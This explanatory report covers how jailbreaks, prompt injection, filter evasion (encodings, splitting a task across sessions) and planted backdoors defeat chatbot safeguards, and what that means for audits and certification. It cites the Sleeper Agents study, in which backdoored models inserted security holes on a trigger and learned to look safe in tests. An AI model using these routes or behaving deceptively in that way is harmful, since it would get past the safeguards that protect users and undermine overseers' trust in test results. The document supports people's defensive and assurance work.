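# What jailbreaks mean for the safety claims and certification of deployed chatbots

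## Restricted behaviours, prompts and safety claims

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot that gets it to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and add filters and other controls. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that the first chatbots were trivial to jailbreak. Jailbreaking has since become much harder, though no developer has made it impossible. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a new model, Claude Fable 5, from all users for more than two weeks because the US government had restricted it over a reported jailbreak.

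A restricted behaviour is one that a developer tries to prevent, and a safeguard is any measure meant to prevent it. A safety claim is a statement that a system is safe enough in a specified setting, against specified users, for a specified time. A hospital or bank that buys a chatbot relies on such claims. A jailbreak is evidence against a safety claim, but its strength depends on exactly what the claim covered, which is hard to tell without knowing what a chatbot consists of.

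### The parts of a deployed chatbot

The chatbot that a customer talks to combines a language model, which is a large neural network that produces text, with operator instructions, classifiers, account rules and monitoring. The operator places written instructions before every conversation, and the customer usually does not see them. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read the prompts or the answers and block those they score as harmful. Account rules set who may use the system and how much. For monitoring, staff or software review past conversations for misuse.

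A phone company might put a customer-service bot on its website and tell it never to quote a competitor's prices. The company can rely on that instruction alone. It can also train the model to decline such questions, add a classifier that blocks any answer with a rival's name next to a sum of money, admit only registered customers, and read the logs every week. Each of these measures can fail while the others still work. A price-comparison site can rent the same model and instruct it to quote competing companies' prices.

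Anthropic has sold one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It released Fable 5 to the general public with what it calls its strongest safeguards ever. It released Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request, the system passes that request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, so a Fable 5 customer may be getting answers from two models.

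A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and a result for the model alone can make the product look safer or less safe than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, lists two versions of a model that an auditor may need to see. Auditors can use the production version, with every safeguard on, to see how the system behaves in the world, and a version with minimal safeguards to see capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

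### Why refusal training leaves the ability in place

A model first learns from an enormous quantity of text, which teaches it subjects such as chemistry and programming. The developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests. In a simple form of this training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model until it is likely to refuse requests of that kind. The developer also has to keep the model from refusing everything. For example, the training method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) mixes in 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, all paired with helpful answers.

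This procedure changes which answer is likely to follow which request, but it does not delete the model's knowledge of the chemistry. A request unlike those in the training set may still get the answer the developer wanted to suppress. Deleting an ability outright would often sacrifice too many legitimate uses. For example, people who protect networks look for software flaws every day, as do people who attack them, so Anthropic classes requests for this work as ambiguous.

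The clearest evidence comes from comparing models' answers to the same requests with and without a jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 plainly worded hazardous requests to eight downloadable models, then reworded the requests using known jailbreak techniques and tested the models again. For requests about weapons capable of indiscriminate harm, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. The first figure largely measured refusal and gave little indication of what the models could produce once refusal failed.

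The exact rates are open to some doubt. In a check against human labels, the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers, and the scoring rules count an answer as unsafe if it merely condones the act. For both reasons, 17.85% is not an estimate of how often the models gave usable instructions. Three of the eight models did better under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues could not explain why. Only the direction of the change for weapons, averaged over the eight models, holds up despite these doubts.

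Researchers have also looked for the separation inside the model. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) examines three small models that send their internal state through the same layers several times before answering, and tests the effect of cutting the number of passes. With a single pass, one model kept 96% of its capacity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones but only 16% of its measured refusal behaviour. Refusal fell faster than harm detection in all three models. General ability fell too, to 40% in the same model, and only in that model was there statistical support for refusal falling faster than general ability. In these models, at least, detecting a harmful request is separate from declining it, and a model can lose most of its refusal behaviour while still detecting harm. These are small models of an unusual design, however,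 and a large commercial chatbot may be built differently inside.

Better training might narrow the gap but so far has not closed it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*) compared three ways of teaching three mid-sized models to refuse: training on example answers, on examples that include the reasoning behind a safety decision, and on preferences between answers. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability and can be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three, and they warn against treating any of them as a complete defence.

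### Four routes to a restricted behaviour

The phone company's bot can reveal a rival's price in several ways. For example, a customer asks for help with her household budget and mentions the rival contract she is leaving, and the bot fills in what it costs. This is an accident in ordinary use, because she wasn't trying to make the bot reveal the price.

Another customer asks for the rival's price, gets a refusal, and rewords the question until the bot gives it. This is a jailbreak, in which the person typing knowingly works against the safeguard.

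In prompt injection, the hostile instruction is in material the chatbot reads. For example, a customer uploads a leaflet and asks for a summary, and the bot acts on a line in the leaflet addressed to chatbots. Here the customer may be the victim. Prompt injection matters most for systems that browse the web or use other software, and it has its own test suites. Maple and colleagues note that one of them, WASP, scores separately whether an attacker diverts the system from its user's task and whether the attacker achieves their own goal.

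The last possibility is a hidden trigger. Someone with access to the training data may have trained the bot to list every rival's prices whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, such as an expired discount code. The bot behaves as it should without the phrase, and a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it.

The sections that follow are chiefly about jailbreaks by users. Hidden triggers come back where they limit what testing can find.

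### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how many prohibited requests they work on. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few prompts. An early universal jailbreak, known as "Do Anything Now", circulated when ChatGPT was new and worked on requests about hacking, weapons and sexual content.

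Anthropic categorises jailbreaks a little differently, based on its classifiers, which it sets to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests that fall within that margin or are ambiguous. A narrow harmful jailbreak brings out a specific harmful behaviour, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. The difference matters to attackers because a project of any size takes many answers, and someone with only a narrow jailbreak has to find a new one whenever the old one stops working.

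There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. Here the term means one technique that works on most requests in a whole area of harm. Each study sets its own cut-off, which is worth checking when a developer reports that testers found no universal jailbreak. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic stated that nobody had discovered one for Fable 5. Four days earlier, CNAS had pointed out that, according to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works through many steps. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, so both statements can be true. A buyer who read only Anthropic's statement would probably be more reassured than the evidence warrants.

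### Evaluations, audits, certificates and safety cases

People use these four words loosely, sometimes for the same document. They refer to different things, from different hands.

| | What it is | Who produces it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A measurement of some property of the system, such as how often it answers restricted requests | The developer, a government institute, a benchmark organisation or outside researchers | The developer's release team, auditors, technically minded buyers |
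| Audit | An examination of evidence against requirements that somebody fixed beforehand | A qualified examiner, preferably independent of the developer | Customers, investors, insurers and regulators |
| Certificate | A statement that the system or the company has met stated requirements | An independent body | Buyers and the public, who seldom see the evidence |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a safety claim is true | Usually the developer | Whoever decides on release, in the company or in government |

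Much of the vocabulary comes from older industries. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a first party as the supplier of the thing being examined, a second party as someone with a user's interest in it, and a third party as someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. A consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control still counts as first party. By that rule, an outside firm that red-teams a chatbot (tries to make its safeguards fail) on the developer's behalf and under the developer's control produces first-party evidence.

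*What is certification?* (2021), from the former International Accreditation Forum, explains that certification is third-party attestation of a product, a process, a management system or a person. People can therefore mistake what a certificate covers. The best-known certificates, under the standard ISO 9001, concern how a company manages quality, so a chatbot developer could earn one without the certifier ever sending the chatbot a prompt.

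Unlike the other three, a safety case has to include an argument. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, asks for a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable systems write safety cases both for their own decisions and for regulators. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). If an evaluation finds that 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed, the safety case has to explain why that rate is low enough for the chatbot's users and setting, and what happens when an attempt succeeds.

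### A promise about the future, a test of the past

ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which for a claim concerns events that have already occurred or results already obtained, from validation, which concerns an intended future use. A jailbreak test is a record of past results, showing how one configuration answered particular prompts on particular dates. The problem with certifying a chatbot is that buyers want to know how it will behave in the future with people they have never met, and they are likely to read the certificate as an answer.

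The standard itself includes a warning against this. The assurance in a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", in the wording reproduced in *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X. Financial auditors have long faced the same misunderstanding, which they call the expectations gap: the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while the auditor's mandate is much more limited. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to AI, where the gap may well be wider, because developers keep changing the product. They warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

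Even on the day of the test, coverage is limited. The MLCommons benchmark is careful, but it has only 264 starting requests and twelve known techniques, one of which was dropped from the results because the judge could not handle it. It sends each prompt as a single text-only message. A user can hold a long conversation, adjust each message to the last reply, and try a technique that nobody had thought of when Maple and colleagues chose theirs.

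Engineers in other fields support their safety claims with more than tests. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. A test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. They find that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on the developer having looked for problems before release and found none. The criticism is fair, but chatbot developers have less evidence to use in place of tests than aircraft makers do. Refusal training does not remove the model's dangerous abilities, and nobody can yet calculate from the training how strong an attack the refusals will withstand.

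The phone company's tester asks the chatbot for the rival's price in three hundred ways, gets three hundred refusals, and accurately reports the result. The next morning a customer phrases the question in a way that was not on the list and gets the price. A longer list would have made this less likely, but there are proofs, under stated assumptions, that a prompt that works will always exist.

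## Why no developer can promise that no prompt will work

The best known of these proofs is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023). They prove that if training makes a restricted behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back, and they calculate how long that prompt has to be. The proof simplifies how a language model works and doesn't cover the filters around the model, for which other researchers have found separate limits.

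### Two clerks at one desk

A language model gives every piece of text a probability. Wolf and colleagues write that probability as a weighted average of two parts, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved, and call the weight of the ill-behaved part α (alpha). In the phone company's bot, the well-behaved part might never mention a rival's price, while the ill-behaved part quotes rivals freely. If α is one in a million, the ill-behaved part produces only one conversation in a million.

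That weight applies before anyone types anything. A prompt shifts it, because some text is more typical of one clerk than the other, and the model continues a text in the manner of whoever most likely wrote it. The same tendency makes a chatbot useful, since it continues a legal letter as a lawyer would and a recipe as a cook would.

How fast the weight shifts depends on how different the clerks are, which Wolf and colleagues measure by β (beta). When the indiscreet clerk writes a long text, each sentence gets a score. To calculate it, we divide the indiscreet clerk's probability of writing the sentence by the discreet clerk's, then take the logarithm of the ratio. The proof requires the average score to stay above β, no matter how much text came before. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats, and a sentence that scores one nat is about 2.7 times as likely to be written by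 the indiscreet clerk as by the discreet one.

The ill-behaved part must also be reliably bad. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and this part's average score must be no higher than some negative number γ (gamma), whatever the prompt.

From there the argument is short. Let the ill-behaved part write a prompt of n sentences. On average such a prompt carries more than βn nats of evidence, so at least one prompt of that length must carry that much. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds on the ill-behaved part by at least e^(βn). This number grows exponentially with n, so it overtakes 1/α sooner or later, however small α is. Once the ill-behaved part has nearly all the weight, the model behaves about as badly as that part would alone. The theorem gives a length, in sentences, that is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε,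 where ε (epsilon) is any margin one cares to choose:

length = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Reducing α helps the developer surprisingly little, because only its logarithm enters the formula.

### Fourteen sentences or twenty-eight

A simplified version leaves out ε and asks when the two clerks become equally likely. Bayes' rule gives:

odds on the indiscreet clerk = α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)

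Suppose each sentence of the prompt carries one nat. The chance that the indiscreet clerk writes the next sentence then rises as follows.

| Sentences in the prompt | α = one in a million | α = one in a million million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 28 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 34 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

If α is one in a million, the odds favor the indiscreet clerk by the fourteenth sentence, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. If the developer then trains the bot until that clerk is a million times rarer, an attacker needs twenty-eight sentences. For an average score within 0.1 of γ, the full theorem gives slightly higher counts, eighteen sentences in the first case and thirty-two in the second.

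The change is also abrupt. With α at one in a million, a ten-sentence prompt would bring out the indiscreet clerk about once in 45 tries, and a twenty-sentence prompt would do so almost every time. A tester who stopped at ten sentences might report that the bot almost always resists.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common safeguards. If the operator places instructions before the conversation, the prompt length that guarantees a successful attack grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates several answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. At one nat per sentence, choosing from a hundred answers adds about five sentences to the attack. In a conversation, the bot's refusals also make the attack harder, because each one adds well-behaved text that the attacker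 has to outweigh.

Safety training may even shorten the prompt needed to produce bad behaviour. In two sets of measurements, β was about five times as large after a model was trained on human preferences as before. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out. In the worked example, if training cut α from one in a million to one in a trillion but also raised β from one to five, the prompt would shrink from fourteen sentences to six.

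### How well real chatbots fit the proof

In theory, one can always write the model as a mixture of two parts by sorting the training text by source, with the ill-behaved sources in one part and the rest in the other. It is harder to satisfy the assumptions that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every prompt and that each further sentence keeps adding evidence. If sentences stop adding evidence as the text gets longer, the logarithmic formula no longer holds.

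Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, a downloadable model that Meta released in 2023, to be disagreeable, and had the copy write prompts for the original. They estimated from how the two models converged that about three sentences would be enough to change the original's behaviour, which was close to the number it took. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. After the change, some of the original's answers still showed signs of avoiding the bad behaviour.

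Their estimates for Llama models put α between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. At the measured values of β, one to six sentences would still give even odds. The numbers depend on the stand-ins, and the models are old and small by current standards, so the estimates are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how long a prompt today's chatbots would need.

A bigger gap is that the two behaviours tested, being disagreeable and making hostile statements about immigration, take no special knowledge, whereas instructions for a weapon are harmful only if they are correct. The theorem covers how the next sentence scores, not whether an answer of many pages would work, so a jailbreak in this sense could still be useless to the person who found it.

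Limiting the length of prompts offers little protection. Wolf and colleagues note that it could in theory serve as a guardrail, but people paste contracts and whole reports into chatbots, and a limit of a hundred sentences would already annoy many of them. At one nat per sentence, that limit would keep the odds below even only if α were less than about 4 in 10^44.

Finding the prompt may be much harder than proving that it exists. The attackers in the experiment had a copy of the model that they could retrain. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot sees only its answers and has to search by trial and error, while the company may be watching the account. The proof doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for that search, but developers can do a lot to make it harder.

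A developer could also aim for an α of exactly zero. Refusal training does not achieve this because it leaves the knowledge in place, but a prompt cannot bring out chemistry that the model never learned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of the training data can prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill without removing harmless ones. It is unclear how precise this can be, and legitimate users would lose the same knowledge.

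### What filters can miss

The theorem covers the text that the model produces, but the customer of a deployed chatbot receives that text only if the filters let it through. A filter here is anything outside the model that reads prompts or answers and blocks some of them, from a list of banned words to a classifier. If the phone company's filter stops every answer that contains a rival's price, the customer won't see such a price even if the model writes it. A developer might therefore be able to base an absolute promise on the filter, if a filter could be perfect.

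Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can be perfect if it has to judge by meaning. Chatbots write programs, and enforcing a rule against programs that damage files requires determining what a program does when run. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can do this correctly for every possible program. They add that a user and a model may share a way of encoding text that the filter cannot decode, in which case a harmful message can pass as a harmless string.

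This is less damaging than it sounds, because a filter can err on the side of caution and block whatever it cannot analyze. That produces false positives, and a programmer whose code is blocked whenever the filter cannot analyze it will soon look for another chatbot. In the extreme case, a bot can only choose among two hundred answers that the phone company has approved. Its developer could promise that no prompt will produce a rival's price, but few people would call it a chatbot.

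Glukhov and colleagues' other argument is harder to counter. A person can split a forbidden task into parts that are each harmless, then combine the answers. The phone company's filter blocks any answer with a rival's name next to a sum of money. A customer asks what the company's own plan costs and, in another conversation, by what percentage it undercuts the rival. Both answers pass the filter, and she calculates the rival's price herself. A stricter filter could block the percentage too, but it might also block the company's own advertising slogans.

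The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current leading model, includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Monitoring across conversations helps against a user who keeps to one account, but if she spreads the work over three companies' chatbots, no company sees enough to object.

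A filter's computing power also limits what it can catch. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that can do less computation than the model they guard. Using standard assumptions from cryptography, they prove that for some models there are harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. These prompts hide the request behind a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve, which is within the model's capacity but beyond the filter's. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible for any efficient filter. They conclude that no filter that works only from outside the model can make it safe.

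The proof shows that such models can exist but leaves open whether any particular chatbot is one. A developer could also run a filter as powerful as the model, which might roughly double the computing bill. In practice, filters tend to be less capable than the model because they have to process everything quickly and cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute warns of a much simpler version of the problem, in which the attacker and the chatbot exchange messages in a language or encoding that the monitoring model cannot interpret. This is one reason a chatbot may become easier to attack if its developer makes the model more capable without improving the filter.

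OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well a serious filter performed in testing. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or computer security, and a slower model then reasons about whether to block the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of test conversations, the two together caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, these rates don't measure how much gets through in daily use. Still, about one in five dangerous cyber conversations in this set got past the filter, leaving the model's own refusals and the checks on accounts to deal with them.

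Two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that watch the model's internal activity while it writes an answer and can interrupt it. Ball and colleagues' result applies only to filters outside the model, so it does not cover these classifiers. They are a sensible response to the weakness the result identifies, but they come with no proof that they stop every jailbreak.

### Guarantees that cover a few added words

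Some defences do come with a proof. The usual example is erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023). It defends against attacks that add a string of characters, often gibberish, to a plainly harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. Erase-and-check deletes tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes) from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

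Suppose that the filter recognises a certain harmful request, and that an attacker adds at most twenty tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, word for word, so the filter catches it. This is guaranteed whatever tokens the attacker chooses, so there is no need to test them. In the experiments, with a Llama 2 model as the filter, the guarantee held for more than nine in ten of the harmful requests in the test set.

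The guarantee covers up to twenty added tokens, or about fifteen English words. It does not cover longer additions, or an attacker who rewrites the request instead of adding to it, because none of the shortened versions will then match the sentence that the filter recognises. It also does not cover requests that the filter fails to recognise in plain form. The figure of "more than nine in ten" is itself a test result from one collection of requests. The mathematics extends that result to padded versions of those requests, but does not establish how well the filter would do on requests from elsewhere.

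Wider coverage quickly requires much more computation. To cover up to twenty tokens added at the end of a prompt, the defence calls the filter 21 times. To cover just three tokens inserted anywhere in a hundred-token prompt, it has to check about 167,000 versions. Each version is also another chance of a false positive. For example, deleting the last few words of "How do I kill a frozen process?" leaves "How do I kill", which the filter might flag as harmful.

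Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that covers only a specified set of attacks, and that set is usually tiny compared with the range of prompts a person can type. A buyer who hears this claim about a chatbot should therefore ask which attacks the guarantee covers.

### Hidden triggers

All of this assumes that the developer's safeguards fail by accident, but someone may also have planted the failure. In the two-clerks example, a hidden trigger is a phrase so typical of the indiscreet clerk that it supplies all twenty-eight nats at once, so the attacker doesn't need a long prompt.

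Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that a tester's chance of finding the trigger that activates a backdoor, a mechanism planted in the model, can be made negligible. They imagine a customer who pays a contractor to train a model, for instance one that decides on loans. The contractor adds a routine that checks each input for a valid digital signature, the kind of cryptographic stamp that shows a software update comes from its maker. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the contractor wants. On every other input, it behaves exactly as it would without the backdoor.

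Nobody without the contractor's secret key can produce a valid signature in any feasible amount of time, so no feasible amount of testing will find even one input on which the dishonest model differs from the honest one. A stronger result holds for a few simple training methods, where even an inspector who can read every number inside the model cannot find the backdoor. The proofs concern models that sort inputs into categories, and nobody has to build a chatbot this way. But they rule out the general claim that enough testing will find any hidden trigger.

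For language models, the evidence is experimental. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and collaborating institutions (2024, *Sleeper Agents*) trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer. The models are now several generations old. Because the researchers planted the trigger themselves, the experiment is evidence about removing a trigger, not about how likely a model is to acquire one.

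Developers train their models on text from the public internet, to which anybody can contribute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of different sizes from scratch and added documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 documents were enough to teach a model the link, whether it had 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or 13 billion, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. An attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

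Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the largest of these models was still small next to a commercial chatbot. It is less certain whether so few documents could plant a subtler behaviour, or whether that behaviour would survive later training.

Detection has improved too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*) built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It uses the planted examples, which these models tend to memorise and a tester can extract, and the unusual patterns inside the model when a trigger is present. The scanner needs the model's files, so the customer of a hosted chatbot cannot run it. A scan can confirm that a trigger exists, but a scan that finds none is weaker evidence, particularly if someone designed the trigger to evade scanners. A safety claim meant to cover hidden triggers also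 needs other evidence, such as where the training data came from and who could change the model.

### How long the attacks take

Proofs about jailbreaks concern idealised models, but skilled attackers have so far succeeded against real ones too. AISI's safeguards team works with the largest developers to attack their systems, usually before release. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the chatbots answered restricted questions about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

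The institute compares the effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems released six months apart. Both were attacked on biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public technique against the earlier system. The later one took more than 7 hours and a new technique. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, calls this real progress but describes time as a rough measure, because it comes from a small group of specialists who get better with practice. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

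Progress was also very uneven. On one model, according to Davies, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Among the latest models, some developers' systems took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. AISI also found dangerous requests that a chatbot answered without a jailbreak. Models that anyone can download took much less time to jailbreak than well-defended commercial ones, because an attacker can remove the refusals and switch off the filters. They took about as long as commercial systems with weaker defences.

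There is little sign that chatbots become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the gains in robustness to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers and training against attacks. A developer that has not done this work cannot rely on a more capable model to make up for it.

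The 2026 results look similar, although the newer tests concern cyber attacks and can't fairly be compared directly with the biology figures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had specified. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

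For GPT-5.6, which followed in July 2026, AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with AISI attacking and OpenAI repairing. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model searches for software flaws and writes code to exploit them, apparently without making the model less skilled. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

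The system card shows that AISI had information a criminal would not have. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The hours AISI took are therefore best treated as a lower estimate of the time an equally skilled outsider would need, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much longer that would be.

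Hours of human work may also become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing time and on how many failed attempts the developer tolerates before closing the account.

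### Rare, slow and costly

The proofs and the record of past jailbreaks both rule out a promise that no prompt will jailbreak a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model. However, neither the proofs nor the record sets a limit on how difficult a developer can make jailbreaking.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks when OpenAI turned the blocking off, about the same as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10%, and after further repairs it solved none. That is a strong result against one attack, but AISI's team, working on the same family of models with a different approach and inside information, still got through in every round. How much reassurance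 a failed search provides therefore depends on how skilled the searcher is.

Some evidence suggests that the model itself can become harder to fool. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. In another comparison, OpenAI built the test prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so some improvement by a newer one is unsurprising. The evidence is more persuasive because half of those prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and because Astra also did better against attackers who adjust their approach during a conversation.

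Slowing attackers down is useful even though some will succeed. OpenAI estimates that a serious cyber attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker has only narrow jailbreaks, each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000.

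Delay also helps people outside the company. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous skill that only a few well-guarded chatbots have today will probably appear in poorly guarded ones later. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading systems give defenders time to use the same skill, for example to repair software before criminals can attack it.

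Seven hours of an expert's time is a lot of effort to get a chatbot to discuss a rival's phone tariff, but very little to get help with a biological weapon. A developer that stops promising that no prompt will work therefore has to specify which attackers its safeguards should stop and how much effort they should withstand.

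## Wording a safety claim that can be checked

A developer might say on its website, "Our assistant will not help build weapons." To test this claim, an auditor would first have to ask which weapons, which users and how many attempts the developer had in mind. Depending on the answers, the claim might be false for every leading chatbot, or true but so narrow that it covers very little.

A safety claim also has to be about results. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that xAI reported deploying filters against biological and chemical weapons abuse without explaining what it meant by "filters". Even a full description of the filters would not be a safety claim, because a running filter can still let most attacks through. Buhl and colleagues likewise say of safety cases that following a design standard, or testing with the best techniques, does not by itself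 make a system safe enough.

### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What refutes it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute: the behaviour never occurs | A proof, or a design that permits only approved answers | One occurrence | For bots with a fixed set of answers |
| Rate: it occurs in less than a stated share of ordinary use | A random sample of real conversations | A sample with a clearly higher rate | For accidents that do limited harm each time |
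| Effort: a stated attacker needs at least a stated amount of time or money | Attackers of that kind who spent that much and failed | One who succeeds for less | For capable models that the developer hosts itself |
| Inability: the system cannot do the harmful task even with safeguards off | Thorough tests of a version without safeguards | A demonstration that it can | For weaker models, and for models anyone can download |
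| Uplift: a jailbreak adds little to what other tools offer | Comparison of people working with and without the system | People who do much better with it | For information that is easy to find elsewhere |
| Repair: the developer finds and fixes failures within a stated time | Records of past failures, and surprise drills | A failure that stays open longer | Alongside another claim, never alone |

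No general-purpose chatbot can support an absolute safety claim. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a session at AISI in which a chatbot declined several requests about anthrax, then gave a recipe after a program sent it thousands of prompts.

A rate claim covers how often a chatbot fails with people who are not trying to break it. If the phone company draws 300 customer conversations at random and finds no rival's price in them, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such conversations contain one. The 300 questions its tester made up would not support that claim, because customers did not write them.

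A chatbot's refusal score on a benchmark does not measure how often it refuses dangerous requests in ordinary use. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 398 risky biology questions to 52 models, whose refusal rates ranged from about 6% to 96%. Specialists wrote the questions to sound real and to cover the dangerous topics thoroughly, but the set is not a sample of ordinary conversations, and the test included no jailbreaks. The scores are good evidence of where each developer sets the threshold for refusal, but not of how often customers get dangerous answers or how hard it would be for an attacker to get them.

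A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes needs a unit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, uses dollars. Timm and colleagues combined mostly public techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and called one universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of harm. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Against Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of 500 that experts put together, so the cost depends heavily on the attacker's skill. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the report gives a statistical lower bound on the cost, but that bound applies only to attackers who search the same way. The search left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

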